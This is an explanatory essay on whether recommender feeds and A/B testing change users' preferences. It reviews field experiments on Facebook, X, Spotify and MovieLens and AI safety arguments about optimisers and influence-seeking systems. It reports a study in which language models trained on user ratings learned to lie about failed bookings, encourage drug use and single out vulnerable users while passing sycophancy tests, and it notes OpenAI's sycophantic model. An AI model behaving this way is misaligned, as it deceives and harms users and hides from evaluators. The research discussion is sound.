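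OpenAI kept its main business measure. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less inclined to agree with users and better at pushing back on their delusions, but some people found it cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits often do show this, but HH had also done well on them.

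### Training on simulated users

The ChatGPT case doesn't show what a model learns when user ratings are its main reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested this some months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained small language models, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the models learned to lie that a failed booking had succeeded and to encourage drug use by users who wanted encouragement.

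One of the simulations comes close to selecting for chatbot behavior that changes the user. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, and they tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because they wrote the reward for harmful choices into the simulation.

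Another test used simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users were vulnerable, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and treated everyone else properly. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training. An A/B test that averages over all users could miss the same pattern.

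The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples did little to make the therapy model safer, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but began talking people out of travelling.

The models didn't need to plan far ahead to do this, since they trained on conversations of only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. The experiment differs most from a real product in that language models played all the users. Williams and colleagues judged that a trial on real people would be costly and, for conversations like these, possibly unethical.

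## What field experiments show about feeds changing people

Company records can show why managers launched a version, but they rarely show how it affected users. Randomised experiments can show this, though the published ones measured different things. Some recorded exposure (what appeared on the screen), and some recorded what people chose from it. Some used surveys to measure beliefs, such as how good people expected a film to be, and attitudes, such as how warmly they felt about a political party. A shift in preferences is harder to establish, because researchers have to offer both groups the same options and see whether they choose differently.

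### Turning the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta gave some consenting users a chronological Facebook or Instagram feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

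The study detected no change in their political knowledge, polarisation on issues or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one.

A companion experiment kept Facebook's algorithm but cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of the 23,377 people in the study. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that these users saw more content from sources on the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed, including affective polarisation, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. Most of what Americans saw on Facebook came from like-minded sources, but only a small fraction of that was political information or news, so much of what the experiment removed probably had nothing to do with politics.

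These large changes to the feed had no visible effect on attitudes, which counts against the idea that a few months of ranking strongly polarises the average user. But as Milli and colleagues point out, the experiments couldn't capture how ranking affects what people post, because everybody else stayed on the ordinary feed. They also don't show what happens when someone first starts using the algorithm, because the participants had already been using it, some for years.

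### Turning it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching in both directions between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. X users could choose between the two in the summer of 2023. Working independently of X, the researchers recruited active American users, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

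Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed, and roughly half of these switched to the algorithm. The other 3,760 or so had been using the algorithm, and roughly half of them switched it off. The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there, in standard deviations (SD):

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
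|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views, all policy and news questions | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect in every row except the last, while turning it off had no significant effects. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalties and feelings about the two parties didn't change in either direction. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this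 reliably.

The null result for turning the algorithm off is fairly precise. For the combined measure of policy and news views, the published figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. If the algorithm had moved its long-term users by 0.12 and seven weeks without it had undone the change, the estimate should have been close to −0.12.

### How followed accounts carried the effect forward

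Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts in each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also contained 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations.

Many of the added posts came from accounts that users didn't follow, and some users then followed those accounts. X's chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so if these users later turn the algorithm off, they will still see posts from the activists they found through it.

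The data fit this explanation. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. After the seven weeks, posts by conservative accounts would have made up roughly 24% of the chronological feed for people who had used the algorithm and 15% for people who hadn't. Turning the algorithm off had no such effect, because people kept following the same accounts. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

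This could explain why the Meta experiments found no effect. If a feed algorithm affects people partly by changing whom they follow, removing it after several years leaves most of that influence in place. Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed. Leaving reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, it lowered self-reported support for Trump, though the effect missed the threshold set in advance.

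The explanation covers only part of the gap between the studies. Turning on X's algorithm didn't change affective polarisation, so the X and Facebook results agree on that measure. Nobody has published a test of whether turning on Facebook's algorithm changes views on policies and current events among people who had been using Facebook without it. X and Facebook also differ in their content and owners, and people who had chosen X's chronological feed may react differently to new content than those who had chosen the algorithmic one. The result held when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

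It is also unclear whether people's new opinions lasted by themselves or the accounts they followed kept renewing them. To find out, a researcher would have to restore some participants' old lists of followed accounts and see whether their opinions drifted back.

### Changing which posts the algorithm favours

Neither feed setting changed affective polarisation, but experiments that targeted hostile political posts did. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Science*) reports an experiment in which a browser extension reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers targeted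 posts with at least four of these features, which made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 and 1,256 people completed it. Nothing changed for the first three days. For the next seven, one experiment pushed the hostile posts far down the feed, and a parallel one added more of them. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table gives the differences from each experiment's control group, with 95% intervals in brackets:

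| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, during the test | +3.24 [1.21, 5.27] | −2.56 [−4.53, −0.59] |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the test | +2.11 [0.15, 4.06] | −2.48 [−4.79, −0.17] |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.05 [−7.68, −2.42] | +5.13 [2.05, 8.22] |

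A two-degree change is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party have cooled in three years. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any change to their feeds, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment is good evidence for claim (b), that what a feed shows changes people, at least for a short time. The difference in anger had already disappeared by the final survey, the day after the experiment ended. Nobody measured how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted.

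*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much longer test of five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants used the sites on desktop computers with a browser extension, and each person kept the same method, or the ordinary feed, throughout. One method raised posts with constructive qualities such as compassion and curiosity. A second also lowered posts with insults or moral outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and the other with posts that go against stereotypes of the two parties. The last added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

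Taken together, the five methods reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, because they felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The largest estimated reductions came from adding news (0.044 SD) and from the method that lowered outrage (0.042 SD), but the study found no reliable differences among the five.

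An effect this small could be a fluke. The researchers had registered ten primary outcomes, and even if none had changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. But the effect was in the same direction for all five methods, and the result resembles what Piccardi and colleagues found. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but dropout rates were similar across groups.

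People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD). Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence didn't change detectably, even for the people who got extra news.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that these results differ from Meta's because the experiments tested different algorithms. A chronological feed or a feed with fewer like-minded sources isn't designed to contain friendlier posts. The team also expects larger effects if a platform adopts one of its methods, because phones would be included and because politicians and journalists might write differently to suit the new ranking. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

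### Would a company have launched these feeds?

With the challenge's rankings, participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The team says it doesn't know why. One method, a feed of posts chosen to appeal to both parties, instead reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two sites.

Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume platforms have already found the best trade-off between their own interests and society's. The result for X also counts against a simple version of claim (c), in which X's feed became polarising because polarised people spend more time on it. If that were the full explanation, rankings that made people less polarised should have reduced the time they spent on X. But companies measure more than desktop minutes, and the same rankings did reduce time spent on Facebook.

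Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on visits, likes or reposts, but their study was too small to show that a company could remove hostile posts without losing engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts opened X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group. In a study of 727 people, this 2.6% difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference were real, it would be about fifty times as large as the gain that is enough for YouTube to launch a change.

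If the standard deviation of time spent equals its average, a comparison of two groups of 360 people has a standard error of about 7% of that average. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, with all five methods pooled, the standard error would be about 2%. Adjusting for people's earlier behaviour would help, but not nearly enough to detect a difference of 0.05%. Studies of this size can detect moderate changes in attitudes but still miss an engagement effect large enough to decide an A/B test.

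### Choosing from a different menu

If a feed offers more videos from one political side, people will watch more of them even if their tastes stay the same. Liu, Hu and colleagues measured this on a site they built to look like YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). In three of their four experiments, participants watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more. A balanced version offered two from the same side as the video just watched and two from the other side, while a slanted version offered three from the same side and one from the other.

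Liberals with the slanted version chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with the balanced version, while conservatives with the slanted version chose them 12 points less often than their balanced counterparts. Someone picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points because the videos on offer were different, so both results could occur without any change in taste. People did pick videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict, but they already had this preference before the experiment.

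Slightly changing the mix of recommendations after the first video barely changed people's policy views. The researchers measured these views on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 to 0.04, but in most comparisons they found none. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The choice of first video had a clearer effect on moderates, so the videos could persuade people.

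In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, as in the "rabbit hole" that critics of YouTube describe. Across all four experiments, with 8,883 people, Liu and colleagues found no substantial effect on political attitudes. They also checked transcripts of videos that YouTube had recommended and found that chains of recommendations didn't become more extreme.

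The study shows that a change in what people watch is poor evidence that their preferences have changed. But sessions averaged only 23 minutes, so it can't rule out effects that build up over months, or strong effects on a few susceptible people.

### Podcasts after the test was over

To look for a change in taste, a researcher can stop showing people different recommendations and see whether they still behave differently. Spotify's data allow a rough version of this. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed a two-week test from spring 2019 on 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast in the app. Everyone saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of their own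 age group, gender and country.

The personalised shelf raised the number of podcasts played per person by 28.9%, from a low base of 0.077. Almost all of the increase came from people who wouldn't otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have tried one anyway played slightly fewer.

Listening also became narrower. The researchers measured variety with a formula called Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

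Here $s_c$ is the share of a person's listening that goes to category c, such as comedy or news. Someone who listens only to comedy has an entropy of 0. An even split between comedy and news gives 0.69, and a 90–10 split gives 0.33. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with the personalised shelf. Different people's listening also became less alike.

Some of the effect spread to parts of the app that the test hadn't changed. Podcast plays that began in places such as search or the user's own library rose by 10.5%, and their variety fell by 3.3%. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may therefore affect people's preferences. Library plays could also rise without a change in taste, because somebody who finds a podcast on the shelf and follows it can play the next episode from their library. Similarly, X users kept seeing the activists they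 had followed.

The most informative data come from the eleven weeks after the test, when the gaps between the two groups shrank quickly and some disappeared. This was true of both the number and the variety of podcasts played, on the home screen and elsewhere in the app. If the personalised shelf had given people a lasting taste for podcasts, those who had used it should have kept listening more.

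After the test, Spotify removed the shelf for a few weeks and then brought it back in a less prominent place, so podcasts became much harder to come across. This affected both groups equally, but it gave listeners fewer chances to act on any new taste for podcasts.

### Learning what a film is worth

Recommendations can also change what people do by changing what they believe about an item. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated this effect from that of bringing the item to someone's attention. For up to six months in 2021, they followed 1,006 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them.

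For each user, the researchers took the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three sets of 250. The site could recommend films only from the first set. Films from the second set appeared in a survey that showed the poster and title and asked how much the user expected to like the film and how sure they were. The survey made users think about the film without telling them that the site recommended it. The site neither recommended nor asked about films in the third set.

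| Films | Share that users watched |
|---|---|
| Neither recommended nor in the survey | 1.2% |
| In the survey only | 1.4% |
| Recommended | 3.0% |

Attention explains little of the difference. Recommendations also changed what people expected. The researchers model this as a person combining two uncertain estimates of how good a film will be, which gives the standard formula:

$$q_{\text{new}} = q_{\text{old}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_p^2}\,(p - q_{\text{old}})$$

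Here $q_{\text{old}}$ is the rating the user expected to give and p is the site's prediction. The variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_p^2$ describe how uncertain each one is. Suppose a user expects to give a film 6 out of 10 and the site predicts 9. If the two estimates are equally uncertain, the user's new expectation is 7.5. If the user's variance is a ninth of the site's, the new expectation is 6.3.

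In the data, a recommendation made people more certain about a film and moved their expectation towards the site's prediction if they had been unsure, but had little effect if they were already confident. People also looked up the details of recommended films much more often.

A user who watches a film for this reason has learned something about the film, but their taste in films may not have changed. Watching it may teach them more, since people in the study who had seen a film became more certain about similar ones. The participants were volunteers who rated a lot of films, and the researchers relied on them to report what they watched. MovieLens also has no commercial reason to mislead anyone. On a site that does, the same mechanism could raise people's expectations of whatever the company wants to sell.

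### Sorting the results by claim

Claim (a) is about how a company's chosen feed differs from an alternative, so only experiments that include the company's own feed can test it. Experiments with feeds designed by researchers can still test claim (b).

| Experiment | Compares a company's choice with an alternative (a) | Change in people (b) | What it measured in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Yes, content differed | None detected | Attitudes, knowledge |
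| *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* | No, researchers altered the feed | None detected | Attitudes, beliefs |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Yes, content differed | Some policy views, followed accounts | Attitudes, choices |
| Piccardi and colleagues | No, researchers altered the feed | Feelings about the other party | Attitudes, emotions |
| Stray and colleagues | No, researchers altered the feed | Small fall in polarisation | Attitudes, time use |
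| Liu and colleagues | No, researchers built the site | Little or none in attitudes | Choices, attitudes |
| Holtz and colleagues | Yes, recommendations differed | Mostly gone after the test | Choices |
| Aridor and colleagues | No, the site is non-commercial | Expectations of films | Beliefs, choices |

The evidence for (a) is strong. How strong it is for (b) depends on what might change. Expectations of a film and feelings about a political party can shift within days or weeks, usually by a little. None of these experiments cleanly measured a lasting shift in preferences. Spotify's experiment came closest, but the difference it found faded.

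Almost nothing in the table is evidence for or against (c), the claim that versions won their tests partly because they changed people. Most of the experiments compared feeds that no company was deciding whether to launch. X's algorithm changed its users' opinions, which may have helped X keep those users or may have been a by-product of showing them popular posts. Gauthier and colleagues found more engagement and more conservative views in the same experiment, but the same posts could have caused both changes without either change causing the other.

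Spotify's test is the exception, because the company launched the winning version to all users in late May 2019. The gap faded after the test ended, so the shelf probably won by offering people podcasts they already had reason to like. But an interest that lasted only a few days could still have added some plays during the two weeks. This is also only one launch, and the researchers who chose it were interested in variety.

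### How to test whether changed users help versions win

A direct test of (c) needs a large set of past A/B tests, including the failures. For each one, the company already has the gain during the test, T. It would also have to estimate U, the part of that gain that comes from changed users. It can do this as Google did, by measuring the gap that remains between the two groups once both get the same feed. The version would have gained T − U if it hadn't changed anyone.

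If the company launches every version that gains at least c, a change in users was decisive when:

$$T \ge c \qquad\text{and}\qquad T - U < c$$

Here are four invented versions of a video feed, with a launch threshold of 0.05%:

| Version | Gain in the test (T) | From changed users (U) | Gain without it (T − U) | Launched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better choice of cooking clips | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.07% | Yes, and it would have been anyway |
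| Serials near the top | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.02% | Yes, but only because users changed |
| More clips about rare hobbies | 0.03% | 0.05% | −0.02% | No, although users changed the most |
| Misleading thumbnails | 0.03% | −0.04% | 0.07% | No, because users learned to distrust them |

An analyst could first check whether the versions that changed users more also won more often. Even if they did, that wouldn't be enough to show selection *for* changing people. A completely new ranking model might match people's tastes much better than a small adjustment would and also change people more, but it could win only because of the better match. This would be selection *of* versions that change people, like the red marbles in Sober's toy. Selection *for* changing people requires launches like the one with the serials, so the analyst has to count those too.

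If U has a standard error of 0.015% in one test, a true value of 0.02% is hard to distinguish from zero. Averaging U over 200 independent tests reduces the standard error to about 0.001%, so the analyst could estimate the average effect of changed users very precisely but would still be unsure about most individual versions.

Chance could also produce a false positive. If one group happens to contain slightly more people who watch a lot of videos, its version will look better during the test, and the people in that group will keep watching more afterwards, as if the version had changed them. The analyst can reduce this error by adjusting for how much everyone watched before the test. A better check is to repeat each experiment with new people, as Meta did with 167 of its tests, and use the second sample to estimate U.

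Giving the groups the same feed has to mean showing them the same posts. Their feeds can otherwise stay different because of what a model has learned about each group, as happened after the sleep-reminder campaign, or because of newly followed accounts, as the X experiment shows. The company would have to ignore both for a short period when choosing posts. The shared posts would also have to include ones that suit any new taste, or that taste would not show up in people's behavior.

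The company should measure the gap as soon as the test ends, because a taste that lasts ten days can help a version win a two-week test but be gone a month later. With Google's method of moving a few new people to the changed version each day, the company could see the gap growing during the test.

Watch time alone can't show whether U reflects a new preference, a habit or a better idea of what the app offers. The company could ask a random sample from both groups to choose between the same pairs of clips outside the app, and ask whether they are glad about the change.

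Outside researchers can't run this test without a platform's help, because it requires millions of users and a record of the versions that lost. A company that already runs thousands of tests a year would mainly have to add a few days to the end of some of them.

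## Whether the whole system counts as an optimiser

Until a platform runs such a test, the plausibility of claim (c), that versions won partly because they changed people, depends a good deal on what kind of process A/B testing is. If testing and launching reliably find ways to raise a metric, and changing users is one of the easier ways, we should expect some versions to have won that way. If the process is closer to a series of loosely connected business decisions, we have less reason to expect this. AI safety researchers have long debated whether a system made of narrow parts can pursue an outcome, though mostly with far more capable AI in mind.

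### Bounded services and what they add up to

Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services, an arrangement of bounded services with no single agent in charge. Software can build new services, so the collection can grow to cover almost anything people ask for.

Translation is Drexler's standard example of a service. A good translator may need to know a great deal about the world, but its task is finished once it has translated the sentence. A more intelligent system would translate better without acquiring a larger goal. Optimisation can narrow a service, because developers try to cut any computing that the task doesn't need. Software trained by reinforcement learning also counts as a service under Sotala's (2020) definition if it learns in separate episodes, so a ranking model that looks ahead over one session might qualify.

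Drexler denies that a set of services must behave like one agent, even if every service is perfectly rational. There is no standard way to add up the goals of several agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. Developers can also have one service criticise the plans that another proposes. But Drexler also warns of unintended agent-like behaviour, partly because evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors.

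Drexler's analysis of advice shows how this could happen in a feed. Suppose an app describes a film to 100 people, and the film is worth 6 points to anyone who watches it:

| Description | People who watch | Total value | Value per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 | 120 | 6 |
| Exaggerated | 50 | 300 | 6 |

If developers train the service to maximise total value, exaggerated descriptions can raise its score. If they train it to maximise value per viewer, exaggeration gains nothing, because that value doesn't depend on how many people the description persuades to watch. Drexler recommends the second method, but competition between versions could undo its benefit. A company could train its component on value per viewer and then choose a version with 50 views over one with 20. This outer loop of selection would restore the incentive to exaggerate that developers had removed from the inner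 loop of training.

### How the outcome could return

A system can also become an optimiser through its components. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* criticises the idea of making AI safe by limiting it to giving answers and leaving every action to people. Users of a map app want to reach their destination, so a car that drives them there will tend to beat an app that only gives directions. Agents can also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect. One of Gwern's examples is YouTube, which went from predicting the next video a user would watch to using REINFORCE, a form of reinforcement learning.

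Human approval also slows decisions. If a person's check takes half the time of each decision at a high-frequency trading firm, speeding up all the other steps can at most double the pace. Gwern expects competition to remove such checks. Drexler disagrees about the most important decisions, because people have time to deliberate over strategy, and software that could make an excellent decision could also offer them excellent options. Both may be right about feeds. A company might let software approve each of several hundred small, routine launches, while its managers have good reason to keep the strategic choice of north-star metric for themselves. The pressure on components also has limits. X's 2026 rewrite, for example, still ranks posts by predicting what the user will do next.

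In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Trial and error won't help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects people to respond for a while by improving their measures and adding restrictions, until the repairs become too complicated to reason about. People will then find repairs by trial and error too, again using something easy to measure.

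The history of feeds fits the early part of that story. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, and several platforms added quality scores and surveys. Meta chose a survey question according to how well the answers predicted return visits, which is a small instance of the later part. Still, people designed that survey and could explain it, so this is far from the loss of understanding that Christiano fears.

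Christiano also worries about patterns that expand their own influence, as a company obsessed with growth does. A system that performed well only to gain influence would score as highly in training as one that simply did its job, so a search for better systems could keep either. Christiano thinks this holds even if engineers search by tweaking a design by hand. But the system would have to understand the world well enough to treat good performance as a means to something else, and nothing suggests that a model that predicts scrolls has that understanding. A feature that brings people back can persist from version to version without it.

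Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) focuses on processes rather than the individual agents in them. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the group, and it hardly matters who is in front. Talking the whole group out of going may be easier than stopping one person. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised on the idea, explains that the roles in a market can explain such a process better than the particular firms that fill them.

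In Critch's account, competition keeps the process on course, as the walkers do for each other. A feed company can likewise replace its engineers with software agents, or its ranking model with a new one, and go on testing and launching. If it stops pursuing return visits, its users may move to a rival that still does. OpenAI set a target for daily active users even after its experience with the sycophantic model.

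A feed's software can do exactly what its owners want while the unwelcome effects fall on users. Critch's own stories end with automated companies crowding out humanity, and one might object that owners would stop this if their software really served them, but that objection doesn't affect the argument about feeds.

### A definition that can be checked

Researchers haven't settled on a meaning for "optimiser", according to Dovetail, a research group that studies agents. Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) offers a usable definition: an optimising system tends to move from a large set of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed.

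A program that finds the square root of 2 is a simple case. It starts with a guess, x, and repeats this step:

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.004\,x\,(x^2-2)$$

Starting from a guess of 1, the program's first step changes x to 1.004, and later steps bring it to about 1.414. If someone changes x to 3 halfway through, the next step gives 2.916, and later steps bring x back to about 1.414. Billiard balls in motion aren't an optimiser, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because a push leaves it in a new orbit.

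Flint applies the definition to whole systems, including whatever does the optimising. A tree grows towards full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, though no part of it directs the growth. Natural selection produced the tree but doesn't direct its growth either. A person trying to earn money needs a liver, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the optimiser. That person's bank balance has no natural upper limit, so the system has a direction instead of an end point, as does a company trying to raise watch time.

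The tree example is a reason to distinguish a deployed feed from the process that produced it. Suppose a company stopped all its tests and froze the feed's design. The models would keep learning from new logs, but if people started returning less often, little in the feed would bring them back more often, except perhaps a component rewarded for a proxy for retention. With testing, staff or software respond to a fall in return visits by trying new versions and launching those that reverse it. The candidate for an optimising system is therefore the company, its software and its users together.

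### The recommender on five criteria

Calling that combination an optimising system still leaves open how much it resembles an agent. It helps to look separately at five properties and ask where each one is found:

| Property | Components | Selection process | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Towards accurate predictions | Towards higher metrics, within guardrails | Chooses the metrics |
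| Recovery after disturbance | Regain accuracy through retraining | Makes up losses that the metrics register | Repairs other damage if staff notice it |
| Time horizon | Next action, sometimes a session | Days to months | Years |
| Model of the user | Detailed | None in a plain A/B test | Research and staff experience |
| Planning | Rare | None in a plain A/B test | Yes |

It is the selection process that is directed towards business metrics, and the company chooses this target and can easily change it. Flint calls this retargetability and suggests that it is part of what makes some systems resemble agents. Engineers can redirect the agents at YouTube by editing the written list that ranks the metrics by importance, whereas making a tree grow leaves of another shape would require altering the DNA in all its cells at once.

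The system's ability to recover from setbacks also comes partly from the selection process. If a bug that nobody finds reduces watch time by 1%, about 20 launches that each add 0.05% will make up for it. But if a change makes people feel worse without affecting any metric, no test result will prompt a correction. When Facebook's interaction metric reduced daily use on Android phones in India, staff noticed and adjusted the ranking, so this recovery depended on the company as well as on its tests.

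A company could test for recovery by removing a feature that had lengthened sessions and continuing the search from that version, without the option of restoring the feature. If sessions grew longer again by some other route, the search would be tracking session length, and the feature would have been only one way to increase it.

The company has the longest **time horizon** of any part of the system. Google spent years learning how the ads people saw affected their later clicks, and then incorporated the findings into its launch criteria. An ordinary launch decision accounts only for effects that appear during the test or that early measures can reliably predict.

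Only the system's components have a detailed model of the user. They use each person's history to make predictions about them, while a plain A/B test compares two averages and works equally well without any knowledge of the users.

People do most of the planning when they decide what to build next year. The exceptions are components trained to value later rewards and software that chooses which versions to test.

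By Flint's definition, the company, its tests and its users together form an optimising system for the metrics the company measures, but a limited one, because it corrects only what those metrics capture. Flint classes a face-recognition program as an AI service but not an optimising system, and a tree as an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent. The scroll predictor is like the face-recognition program, while the whole system is more like the tree, except that it includes people who have goals.

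How these properties are distributed across the system matters for manipulation. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated combined a long horizon and planning in one component. In most feeds, the models that predict individual users' behaviour have short horizons, while the A/B testing that selects among them has a longer horizon but no model of any individual user. This selection can still favour models whose predictions, when used to determine a feed, bring people back in the second week. The result may look planned, as with the myopic learners that Krueger and colleagues studied.

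### Reasons to doubt it

A sceptic can point out that the gains are tiny and noisy, so the search might just be wandering. Suppose launches change watch time by 0.04% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05%. About one launch in five then makes watch time worse. Over 200 launches, however, the average effects add up in proportion to the number of launches, and the random variation grows only with its square root:

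$$200 \times 0.04\% = 8\% \qquad\qquad \sqrt{200} \times 0.05\% \approx 0.7\%$$

The overall direction is clear even though many of the steps are wrong. But the same arithmetic supports the sceptic on claim (c). If changed tastes add only 0.002% to the average launch, with the same variation, they add 0.4% over 200 launches, less than the 0.7% that chance could easily produce. A company's search can therefore clearly favour more watch time while barely favouring changes to its users.

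Metrics also change, as they did when YouTube stopped maximising clicks. A system whose metric keeps changing won't settle into a stable state, and effects that helped under one metric may disappear under the next. But some effects would survive most of these changes. A habit of opening the app more often raises clicks, watch time, return visits and advertising revenue, so a company could switch between these metrics and still favour that habit.

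People can veto launches, but whether this redirects the search depends on what they can see. Suppose 100 versions pass their tests, 20 of them by changing users. If reviewers reject 30 versions for unrelated reasons, about 14 of the remaining 70 will have passed by changing users, which is still one in five. If reviewers instead recognise and reject half of the 20, the share falls to 10 in 90, or about 11%. Reviewers usually see total gains and guardrail metrics, which don't identify these versions. Even when experts sense a problem, a good test result can outweigh their doubts, as it did at OpenAI.

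The objection that the optimiser is simply the firm is harder to answer. A supermarket that moves sweets to the checkout, sees sales rise and leaves them there is doing much the same thing without any AI. Drexler similarly notes that the world economy already acquires resources and improves its technology without anyone directing the whole. He calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and warns against mistaking them for a will.

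The sceptic is right about the source of the direction. If the company replaced the AI with lists picked by editors and kept testing, it would still be searching for whatever brought people back. Without the tests, most of the models would go on predicting clicks with no push towards retention. AI adds reach, because a single launch can change what a billion people see, in a different way for each of them, while the supermarket has one checkout display for everyone. Reviewers can read the new weights without being able to tell what most of those people will see. This is a difference of degree, but Christiano's argument is also about degree, since it concerns how much better a search gets at reaching measurable goals.

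### If software also decided the launches

Some companies, including YouTube, already let software propose and test changes, but people generally approve the launches. Removing that approval would save little time on any one change. If a change takes three days to write, 14 to test and one to review, dropping the review shortens the cycle from 18 days to 17.

Software can finish more tests than reviewers have time to consider, so a company might let it launch small changes that pass every guardrail.

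This step would change the selection process in several of the five respects. A plain A/B test has no model of the user and no plan, but a language model with access to the logs can generate hypotheses about why people return, design a version that encourages them to return, and use the result to choose what to try next. One piece of software would then combine a model of the user with a plan that spans many tests. It would be much closer to the planning recommender in the simulation, especially if the company judged it by retention over several months.

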